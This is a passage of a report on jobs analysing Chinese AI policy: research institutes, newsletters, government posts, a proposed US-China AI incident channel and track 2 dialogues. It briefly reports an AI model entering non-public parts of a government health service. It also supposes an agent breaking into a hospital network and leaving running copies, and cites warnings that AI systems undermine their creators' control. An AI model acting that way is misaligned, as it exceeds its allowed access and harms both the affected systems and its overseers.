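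The last step is writing for someone who has to decide something. Sinification, a British charity that translates Chinese policy debates, wanted its next analyst to give every text a clear "so what" and to produce quick reads within 24 to 72 hours, according to Sinification's *China Analyst / Researcher / Editor*, a vacancy from autumn 2025. For an official preparing the next US-China exchange on AI, the CAICT report might come down to this:

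CAICT, a testing body under the industry ministry, rated nine of 15 Chinese coding models medium risk and two high risk. Its testers take cyber misuse seriously, but we don't know whether the ministry will act on the results. An analyst could ask how CAICT runs its attack tests and whether it will publish results by model name.

### The research institutes

The Carnegie Endowment combines Chinese-language sources with fieldwork and data. It also brings together experts from the two countries. Scott Singer, who co-directs its China AI work with Matt Sheehan, runs track 2 dialogues. Singer has an Oxford doctorate in international relations, studied Chinese in Taipei and is professionally fluent, according to Carnegie. His team is small. Carnegie's *China AI Initiative* page listed ten people in late 2026, but only four remain after excluding two who lead wider Carnegie programmes, two visiting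 researchers and two nonresident scholars.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University relies more on data. Its research analysts build data sets, review technical literature and help brief policymakers. In 2026 CSET was setting up a frontier AI team whose subjects include Chinese frontier models, and in the autumn it was still looking for someone to lead the team. IAPS had four full-time staff on international strategy and planned to hire one or two researchers and a new manager. Its analysts choose many of their own projects but also answer urgent requests from officials, and some of their writing stays private.

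GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies geopolitics among other topics. According to GovAI's *Visiting Position*, former scholars have gone on secondment to governments, and at least one used the post to launch an organisation for cross-border AI dialogues. GovAI was hiring in July 2026. One of its research scholars, Zilan Qian, is also a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, so adding up the names at each institute would count some people twice.

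Many people who write about Chinese AI aren't employed by the organizations that publish their work. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis sent three contributors to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), China's largest AI event, in Shanghai in July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the resulting report, has four authors: two honorary nonresident fellows, one affiliated researcher and one person who works elsewhere. DigiChina, a Stanford project, asked six specialists to assess the May 2026 Beijing summit for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and all six listed another employer or institution as their affiliation. Writing for such outlets is a good way for an analyst to become known, but it rarely pays enough to live on.

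MERICS is the largest European institute that studies only contemporary China. It says it has about 20 experts, who come from seven European countries, China, Singapore, Australia and the United States. Only some of them cover AI, including senior analyst Wendy Chang, who also covers China's technology companies and wider digital sector.

Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations have broader China programmes. In 2025 Brookings advertised for a *Fellow/Senior Fellow, China Center* and asked applicants for a full list of publications and a statement of research priorities, so the post suited an established scholar better than a beginner. The Council was still publishing work on China in 2026, including the article on lost training programmes.

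Academics have more freedom to choose their subjects, but they also have to teach and publish. Ding, an assistant professor, produces "(sometimes) weekly" translations, as he calls them, alongside that job. Georgetown master's students can work for CSET as research assistants, though the projects open in autumn 2026 were about military systems and space debris.

Funding sources affect how secure these jobs are. Carnegie and Brookings have endowments and raise money from donors. A private German foundation, Stiftung Mercator, founded MERICS, according to Devex's *Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS)*. Newer AI institutes depend more on a few philanthropists. Coefficient Giving paid for the launch of CSET in 2019, has supported GovAI, and in 2026 gave ChinaTalk a grant for its latest round of hiring. If one such funder changed its priorities, several employers would be affected at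 once.

### Newsletters, translation and news reporting

The newsletter ChinaTalk, which Jordan Schneider started alone, made its first two full-time hires around the beginning of 2025 and listed a team of five by 2026. Advertising and grants fund it, and its past funders include the AI company Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, it looked for new staff through a contest with $50,000 in prizes. Applicants submitted one paragraph per idea, and ChinaTalk paid $250 for each idea it wanted developed. This gave people without connections a low-effort way to seek a job there.

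Most newsletters don't earn enough to pay a staff. ChinAI gives everyone the same content and asks readers who can afford it to subscribe. Those subscriptions pay for outside contributors, but Ding makes his living at his university. Concordia AI publishes AI Safety in China alongside its other work.

Pure translation is an even narrower field. In 2022 Schneider still saw a lot of unused value in summarising Chinese sources for English readers. Machine translation has improved greatly since then, and a bare English version of a Chinese standard is now easy to get. Employers still need people who can catch errors such as software translating "content security" as "safety". The Sinification analyst, for instance, was expected to commission outside translators and edit their work, as well as translate.

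Translators can lose their jobs even when their work is excellent. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute translated central texts of Chinese military doctrine, including two editions of the *Science of Military Strategy*, according to War on the Rocks. After the decision to remove all the institute's civilian posts, its director told Military Times that he didn't know whether the translations would stay online. Charities can lose their funding even faster. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in early 2025, Freedom House suspended its database of protests in China, according to Mint's *US foreign-aid halt is making scrutiny of China even harder*.

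Reporters find out things that no published document contains. At the Shanghai conference, leaders of Chinese AI laboratories told Alvin Graylin, one of the Asia Society authors, that they felt no government pressure to stop releasing open-weight models. That same month Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. By October China had new export controls on AI, so the reporters' sources seem to have been better informed or more candid than the laboratories' leaders. Few news organisations appear to employ anyone to cover Chinese AI alone. It is usually part of a technology or China beat, so a reporter's pay and job security depend on the newsroom rather than on interest in the subject.

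### Requirements and pay

Five vacancies from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of what employers want. One of them, MERICS's *Analyst (m/f/d) Chinese Science, Technology and Innovation*, closed in February 2025. HSK is China's official Mandarin test for foreigners, and level 4 is roughly intermediate.

| Post | Degree and experience | Chinese | Pay and contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, China-watching researcher, 2026 | No degree named; knowledge of AI governance | About HSK 4 or above | $61,000–130,000 by seniority; permanent |
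| CSET, research analyst, 2026 | Bachelor's; two years of research; a statistics language such as Python or R | Not required | $72,000–80,000 |
| ChinaTalk, entry-level researcher, 2026 | None named; a contest entry is the best way in | None named | From $100,000, with a possible bonus |
| MERICS, technology analyst, 2025 | Bachelor's; a master's is welcome | HSK 5 | No figure given; two years at first, with a commitment to make it permanent |
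| Sinification, analyst and editor, 2025 | Master's; two years of China research; has lived in China | Proficient | £30,000–40,000; 12 months, longer if funds allow |

Sinification's post has the longest list of requirements, including experience with surveys, fundraising and briefing diplomats, but pays the least, at around half of ChinaTalk's starting salary. Five vacancies are too few to establish a rule, but this is probably because Sinification covers Chinese debates in general, while the others can draw on the money now going into AI. Excellent Chinese doesn't seem to raise pay much by itself. IAPS tests applicants on Chinese policy documents but expects even strong candidates to need a dictionary or machine translation, and CSET studies Chinese frontier AI but doesn't require its junior analysts to know any Chinese.

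A job's formal requirements can also be misleading. ChinaTalk's advertisement doesn't mention a degree, but four of the five people on its team page studied at Yale, Harvard or Stanford.

Pay at the older institutes starts low and rises steeply with seniority. Carnegie Endowment's *Research Assistant, Sustainability, Climate, and Geopolitics Program* (2026) offered $50,000 to $53,000 in Washington for a climate post, which gives an idea of what assistants there earn. Carnegie Endowment's *Research Scholar, Technology and International Affairs* (2025) offered $110,000 to $205,000 for fellows and senior fellows in technology. A doctorate helps at that level, and Carnegie strongly preferred one for a similar post on South Asia. GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026) offered £75,000 to £103,500, which is unusually high for British policy research. A research analyst at Rhodium Group, a private firm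 that sells analysis of China's economy, typically starts at $93,173 with a target bonus of 15%, or about $107,000 in total.

### Do analysts exaggerate the threat from China?

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and wrote part of the Asia Society report, complains that analysts often portray Chinese leaders and regulators as reckless, anxious or rigid. She thinks Washington cares too much about a lead of a few months at the frontier. She reads Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai as a sign that Beijing wants to spread AI widely by keeping it open, and so rejects the idea of an arms race. If she is right, analysts who present each new Chinese model as a challenge are pushing the United States into a race against a country with different goals.

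Analysts have motives to exaggerate, since alarming findings attract readers and officials. A newsletter that has taken money from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, should also expect questions about its coverage of them. These are good reasons to check an analyst's work, but they don't show that anyone has distorted anything.

Careful reading of sources often makes Chinese AI look less threatening, though analysis doesn't always reassure people. IAPS analysts, for example, published a correction of the claim that China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of building AGI. Chinese engineers told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, but he also came back convinced that Washington underestimates China's strength in robot hardware and supply chains.

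This answers the charge of exaggeration better than it answers the worry about a race, because even an accurate report that Chinese models are catching up can speed up a race. Analysts can't control that, but they can at least write "Alibaba" or "the industry ministry" instead of "China", and report weaknesses as carefully as strengths.

### Do they trust official safety language too much?

Loke's argument is open to the opposite complaint, because it relies heavily on a speech by Xi. She also points to China's actions. The country has regulated generative AI since 2023, and Chinese companies have still released strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3. But the export controls are hard to reconcile with a policy of openness.

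Alex Colville of the China Media Project made this complaint in 2025 about Sheehan and Singer at Carnegie, and about Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that China cares about "the same safety risks as us". To compare the language with practice, Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Z.ai and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some but also promoted government initiatives.

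Clark's sentence is hard to defend as written. Carnegie's position is more careful than Colville's criticism suggests. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) argued that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, but its summary adds that these concerns remain linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Colville's chatbot test and the standard he cited are evidence about censorship, not catastrophic risk.

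The CAICT report is better evidence, and it partly supports each side. CAICT itself observes that Chinese tests focus on compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks, which is close to what Colville argued. But CAICT also put real effort into measuring whether models would write attack code, which has little to do with censorship. CAICT's president has publicly stressed the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, but the report doesn't cover them, so on these risks official statements did go further than the testing.

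Two of the Asia Society authors left the same conference with different impressions. Paul Triolo found Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and an AI safety researcher joked to him that the remarks could have been the researcher's own. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and he found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Much of the difference arose because Triolo concentrated on the institutes that design tests, while Graylin heard from developers and people near the regulators.

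These analysts agree that enforcement is the weak point. Graylin and colleagues report Triolo's observation that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor whose interview ChinAI recommends, says the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and rely mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government. An analyst who wants to know whether enforcement is changing would learn more from named results in CAICT's 2026 tests than from another speech, especially if a developer then fixed or withheld a model that had failed.

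## Which government and international jobs use this expertise?

Few officials seem to work only on Chinese AI. The subject comes up in trade talks, export licensing, intelligence reports and congressional hearings, and the person who deals with it is usually a trade negotiator, a licensing officer or a committee aide. Someone who searches only for vacancies with "China" and "AI" in the title will miss most of these jobs.

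### Talking to Beijing

The Treasury has a leading role in US AI talks with China, mainly because it already ran the trade talks. In September 2026 the two governments held a first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of those trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched, since the Treasury has little history in AI and many other agencies want to take part.

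A China specialist at the Treasury can tell Bessent what his counterpart, He Lifeng, is able to deliver. He Lifeng oversees finance and the trade talks, but the CAC, which clears chatbots for launch, is in a separate chain of command under another senior leader, Cai Qi. If He Lifeng promised that Chinese companies would test their models in a certain way before release, keeping that promise would depend on officials outside the talks.

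The National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, coordinates the departments and prepares the president's meetings. Julian Gewirtz, a former NSC senior director for China, told ChinaTalk that Biden's officials had to push hard to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda. Beijing was unhappy about American export controls and at first wasn't interested. It agreed to discuss AI safety after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. Gewirtz isn't sure whether the Americans persuaded the Chinese or wore them down.

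The State Department runs the embassy in Beijing and most routine diplomacy. The Trump administration put more than 100 NSC staff on leave in May 2025, and State laid off staff two months later. State no longer has the post of envoy for critical and emerging technology, whose acting holder helped lead the 2024 Geneva talks. But it does have a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, IAPS researchers Elmgren and Koh expect the bureau to deal with threats from AI models with advanced cyber capabilities.

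People who do this work can expect many of their proposals to fail. For ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, veterans of official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden rated twelve possible topics for talks on AI safety. They mostly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding.

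### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules on which chips and other technologies Chinese buyers can get, and decides on licence applications. Its officials need to know who the real buyer is. Global Times reported that on 16 November 2026 the department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese developers can rent chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, so officials enforcing such a rule have to find out which developers rent, from whom, and through which subsidiaries. Much of that information is in Chinese company registers and technical papers.

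The Treasury and the State Department helped BIS draft the November restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Both departments also take part in talks with China, so a China specialist in either may have to work on those talks as well as on rules that China objects to.

One example of the conflict is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence. Asia Society counts the academy among the few Chinese institutions with real skill in testing models, and thinks the listing would make it awkward to include the academy in talks. A specialist may not be able to stop such a listing, but can at least point out beforehand that it could hinder talks.

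Export controls can also help Chinese developers. In 2026 the Commerce Department used its export regulations to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Asia Society suspects that the order encouraged other countries to look at Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. BIS would benefit from someone who can judge which Chinese models are good enough to gain users from such an order.

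### Intelligence and Congress

Intelligence analysts combine secret and public sources to judge, for example, how close a Chinese developer is to the leading American developers or how the Chinese military uses commercial models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and defends government networks, has a growing role in testing American models for cyber risks. The Energy Department's laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological misuse may be one of the easier subjects for technical exchange with China, because neither government wants such capabilities to spread. A weapons scientist who learns how Chinese regulators classify these risks could therefore be useful in such exchanges without having trained as a China specialist.

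Congressional staff draft bills, brief members and write questions for hearings. Party leaders in Congress appoint the twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and a small staff researches its hearings and annual report. A careful researcher on that staff can make a visible difference, for example by checking the evidence behind a proposal such as the commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

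Committee jobs depend on elections, because the majority party in each chamber controls most of the posts. Republicans suffered setbacks in the November 2026 midterms, so some aides will probably lose their jobs and others will have a chance to be hired.

The usual ways in differ a good deal. Most civil servants are on the General Schedule (GS), a pay scale with 15 grades.

| Employer | Usual way in |
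|---|---|
| Treasury, BIS, State Department civil service | An advertised post, often at GS-7 with a strong bachelor's degree, GS-9 with a master's (about $70,000 in Washington) or GS-11 with a doctorate |
| Foreign Service (diplomats) | A written test and an oral assessment; State teaches Chinese to those it sends to China, which takes about 88 weeks |
| NSC | A loan from another agency, or a political appointment; rarely a first job |
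| Intelligence agencies | A direct application, then a background investigation that can take many months |
| Congress and the Review Commission | An internship or fellowship, then direct hiring by the office |

In February 2025, Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a well-known route into federal agencies for people with advanced degrees. The CIA reportedly planned to cut about 1,200 posts over several years, partly by hiring fewer people. Congress is the most open of these employers to beginners, because each office chooses its own staff and many posts don't require a security clearance.

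### Who would answer the incident channel?

The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could create new jobs, but it isn't yet clear what kind. As of 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

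The State Department already does something similar through its National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with Russia and other countries around the clock. According to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, watch officers proofread each outgoing message and check that it has the right format and complies with the treaty. More staff review the message, and the centre then sends it in English within a set time. Incoming messages are often in a foreign language, so the watch officers translate them before passing them to other agencies. The centre also handles notifications of international cyber incidents (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*).

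Most of this work is routine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) found that staff at the American and Russian centres contacted each other every two hours to test their line. These tests keep the staff practised and show at once if the line is down.

An AI channel would need more technical judgement. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If an American company's AI agent similarly broke into a Chinese hospital network during a training exercise, the company would first have to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then can they agree on a threshold for telling each other.

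Next, an engineer would have to judge the report by reading the agent's logs to find out whether it acted on its own, what it changed and whether copies are still running. Triolo thinks there would "likely need to be some technical staff dedicated to this function", either at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulatory bodies. In the US, the obvious place for these staff is CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, which already works with the leading companies.

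A more senior official then decides whether to notify Beijing. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and wants both leaders to learn quickly of anything that affects nuclear command systems. The official would also need to know what the message might reveal, since a full description of the break-in could teach its readers how to repeat it.

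Reports from China are the hardest to translate. A Chinese official might write of an *anquan* incident (安全事件), which can mean a security breach or a safety accident. If the translator guesses wrong, Washington may think that someone attacked a Chinese hospital when a machine failed. Watch officers at the U.S. State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center worked in six languages in 2020, and the centre doesn't list Chinese among them. TIME reported that the centre has since experimented with machine translation in case it can't staff more languages day and night. That would reduce the need for linguists, though a person who knows both the language and the technology should still check ambiguous alerts.

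Even a well-staffed channel would employ few people. Staffing one seat around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes about five people once leave and sickness are included. Having one linguist and one engineer on every shift would therefore require about ten posts in Washington, plus a few managers and the people who maintain the line.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department should host the American end of the channel for reporting accidents, with CAISI's support, and that China's Foreign Ministry should work with the CAC on the Chinese end. The American director could come from State and the deputy from CAISI, as at the nuclear centre, where a diplomat is in charge and a military officer is the deputy. They would limit the channel to technical facts and leave blame for others to decide, which should make it easier for both sides to report an accident promptly.

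Skilled staff can't ensure that the other side answers a hotline. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after an air collision in 2001. A separate military line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Elmgren and Koh hope that civilian hosts and regular use will protect a new channel from political quarrels. Their hope is sensible, but the history of the existing lines gives little reason for confidence.

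Partly for this reason, some specialists would rather put the effort into regular contact between experts. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings to agree on definitions and review past incidents, with separate groups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes Triolo's hopes for agreed red lines as too ambitious and recommends lasting ties between technical experts inside key agencies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has low expectations of a hotline, told ChinaTalk that he would rather see working-level talks about how to test models. Experts in such talks would have to be careful about what they share, because learning how to test for a dangerous capability can also help a developer build it. These proposals would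 create less night-shift work and more work for engineers who can explain their methods to Chinese counterparts without revealing too much.

### Agencies that know and agencies that decide

Asia Society's main argument is that the people who understand frontier AI models and the people with power over them work in different places. CAISI has more experience testing models than any other part of the US government, but it can't require a company to submit a model or delay a release. The NSA has far more influence and its own AI experts, but its main business is intelligence. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, has tried to take the lead, although it focuses mainly on network defence.

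Responsibility for AI is also divided in China. The Foreign Ministry represents the country abroad but relies on outside experts and can't give orders to the CAC or the industry ministry. CnAISDA, CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart, leaves testing to its member institutions. An American official with a question about a particular model may therefore have to approach several institutions.

Staff turnover makes this worse on the American side. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Zhuang Rongwen, by contrast, has led the CAC since 2018. An American negotiator may therefore face someone who remembers previous rounds better than anyone in Washington does.

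Asia Society also blames the failure of the 2024 Geneva channel mainly on the choice of generalist diplomats and NSC officials to run it. Gewirtz's simpler explanation is that senior officials in the new Trump administration openly mocked AI safety and didn't want a dialogue. Having engineers in the delegation is unlikely to have changed their minds. Technical staff matter more now that both presidents have endorsed the talks, but Asia Society reported that US officials, including those from CAISI, had not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

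### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

Britain has its own government dialogue with China on AI. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department and coordinates its AI work, co-chaired the dialogue for China. The Foreign Office therefore needs officials who can prepare such meetings, and UK AISI, which tests frontier models, needs people who understand Chinese developers. Oliver Guest, who ran the international strategy team at IAPS, moved to UK AISI in 2026. Karson Elmgren, who worked on the incident channel proposal, succeeded him at IAPS.

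A British minister promised a China Pathway for a small number of new entrants from 2026, but it isn't clear whether anyone has started on it. This appears to be the planned "China Fast Stream", named after the civil service's graduate scheme, that a ChinaTalk reader welcomed. Graduates should check the current list of Fast Stream schemes before counting on the pathway, and apply to the general or diplomatic schemes as well.

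In Brussels, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, including Chinese models offered in Europe. It recruits lawyers and technical specialists, often on temporary contracts. Knowing Chinese would help them follow a Chinese developer's documentation and compare what the company tells European and Chinese regulators. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic corps, has a delegation in Beijing. It takes many of its diplomats from national foreign ministries, so a person can also join it after working for their own country's ministry.

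Singapore's government does business with both American and Chinese developers and has an AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University. Many Singaporean officials already read Chinese, so an applicant there probably gains more from technical skill or knowledge of how Chinese ministries work than from the language alone.

### The United Nations and China's new organisation

In July 2026 the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with all 193 member states invited. An independent scientific panel prepared its first report for the meeting, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel's members are outside experts, so the paid jobs are mostly in the secretariat that supports it. Young people often enter the UN as Junior Professional Officers, whose own governments fund their positions. Permanent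 posts are scarce, and the UN cut thousands of positions in its 2026 budget.

China has also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

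WAICO therefore exists at least as a signed agreement, but there is no clear evidence that the agreement has taken effect or that the organisation is hiring. When it recruits, citizens of member states will probably have the best chance, since intergovernmental bodies usually favour them. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, which may create work for teachers and programme managers before WAICO itself has many posts.

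### Access and its price

The best reason to work for a government is that officials take part in talks and decisions, or work closely with someone who does. This access varies by post. A Treasury aide who briefs Bessent before he meets He Lifeng has it, but a CAISI engineer whose evaluation stays unpublished may not.

Political appointees usually leave when the presidency changes hands. Career civil servants used to be fairly safe from this, but the State Department's 2025 layoffs included career experts. People who leave can use their experience elsewhere. Chris McGuire, formerly of the NSC, now studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Gewirtz can now speak publicly about work he once had to keep private.

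Officials give up some of that freedom while in office. Those with access to secrets must submit much of their writing for review, even after they leave, and may need permission to visit China. A China specialist who can't publish or travel also finds it harder to keep up with the country. Elmgren, who works at a think tank, went back to China in 2026 for the first time in eight years and then invited strangers to criticise his unfinished proposal. An official working on the same channel could hardly have done either as freely.

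A career post in government is probably worth these drawbacks for someone with a technical or legal skill and the patience for policy changes, particularly while the two governments are still deciding how the incident channel will work. A researcher whose main strength is explaining China to the public gives up more by joining. Elmgren and Koh were able to propose a detailed design for the channel from outside government.

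## Who organises talks between Chinese and foreign AI experts?

Non-profits, universities and think tanks organise most unofficial talks on AI between China and other countries. Many of the participants are famous, but few people organise such talks for a living. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the best-known meetings between Chinese and Western computer scientists, described itself as a team of nine when hiring in late 2025.

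Most of these meetings are track 2, meaning they are only for experts from outside government, though the boundary isn't always clear. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, an assistant chief executive at Singapore's government agency for digital technology signed the joint statement. Some Chinese participants work for institutes that answer to a ministry.

### How a dialogue works

Organisers first need a subject that both sides want to discuss and can make progress on in a few days. The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which covered red lines for AI development in Beijing in March 2024, deception by AI systems in Shanghai in July 2025, and AI-enabled attacks in London in April 2026.

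The organisers then choose the participants. Two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and two Chinese ones, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started IDAIS in 2023. Their reputations presumably help attract people with political experience, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. People from companies matter too, because they can act on what the participants agree. The chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research both signed the Beijing statement.

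Organisers publish little about how they clear a meeting with governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Western academics typically have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and look for military links. On the Chinese side, two employees of the testing body CAICT signed the Shanghai statement, very likely with CAICT's permission. Export controls may also affect who attends. Leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the first three IDAIS statements, but nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai. The United States had put the academy on the Entity List four months earlier, though that may not be why nobody signed.

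The meetings are short. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day on technical and regulatory questions and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, so the drafters need wording that means the same in both, which is hard with a word like *anquan*.

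Junior staff do most of the practical work. The Safe AI Forum advertised for an events associate to arrange venues, catering, interpreters, transport and printed materials, negotiate with suppliers, and travel abroad four to eight times a year. It asked for about two years of events experience or unusual organisational skill, but did not ask for Chinese language skills. Junior researchers help find topics and prepare papers. A director or one of the scientists is more likely to invite a former minister or brief a Politburo member.

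### The Safe AI Forum

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum in late 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, a technical AI safety non-profit. It became an independent organisation in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Heide has a bachelor's degree in politics, philosophy and economics. He started out as an analyst researching Chinese technology policy at MERICS and two consultancies, then worked at GovAI. Saad Siddiqui, who supports IDAIS as a researcher, was previously a management consultant in Singapore and a fellow at GovAI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Saad Siddiqui*.

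The events post paid between $68,750 and $96,082. Harsimran, in *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate/Specialist*, offered up to $120,102 for a role that was about 40% recruitment and the rest internal systems and administration. The forum has also advertised six- or 12-month research fellowships at $80,000 to $140,000 a year, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Safe AI Forum*. These are good salaries for a small non-profit, but vacancies are rare, and 80,000 Hours' *Safe AI Forum* listed no open roles in June 2026. The two job advertisements don't name the donors who fund the work, so applicants may want to ask who they are and how long their grants last.

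For example, the forum met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the annual AI conference WAIC, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners. The resulting statement warns that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. It calls for governments to require safety evidence from developers, for red lines that an international body could help verify, and for research into systems that are safe by design.

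The 32 signatories include CAICT's head of AI research, three of the Safe AI Forum's own staff, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Around the same time, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, who is Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the official summaries don't reveal which AI risks they discussed.

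### Concordia AI

Concordia AI organises dialogue between Chinese and foreign AI experts and publishes analysis. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, speakers at its 2026 WAIC forum included Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of the newsletter, and in July 2026 the organisation released a new edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report with an interactive website. It also tests models.

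Some of these talks are private. At WAIC in 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Concordia AI reports on institutions whose cooperation it needs. For example, it wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and invited the laboratory's director to speak at its forum. Its newsletter still criticises such institutions, despite the possible incentive to flatter them. When CAICT published examples of how companies carry out their safety pledges, Concordia AI called the examples "relatively generic" and found few details about individual companies.

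### Brookings, Tsinghua and the International AI Safety Report

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It is more about defence policy than computer science, and is mostly private. Staff probably organise it alongside their research, so someone who wants to do this work would look for a research post at either institution. CISS scholars also publish their own proposals. Sun Chenghao, for instance, wants other nuclear powers to join the understanding that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, according to AI Safety in China.

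Chinese and Western experts work together on the International AI Safety Report without having to negotiate a political statement. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, and Britain provides the secretariat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had more than 100 contributors, including Yao and Zhang. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the experts decided what to write. According to Bengio, quoted in the commentary *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), the US government commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version.

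There is some evidence that the report influences debate in China. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited it in an essay on how China and the United States could coexist. The essay used the report to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue.

### What can rivals safely discuss?

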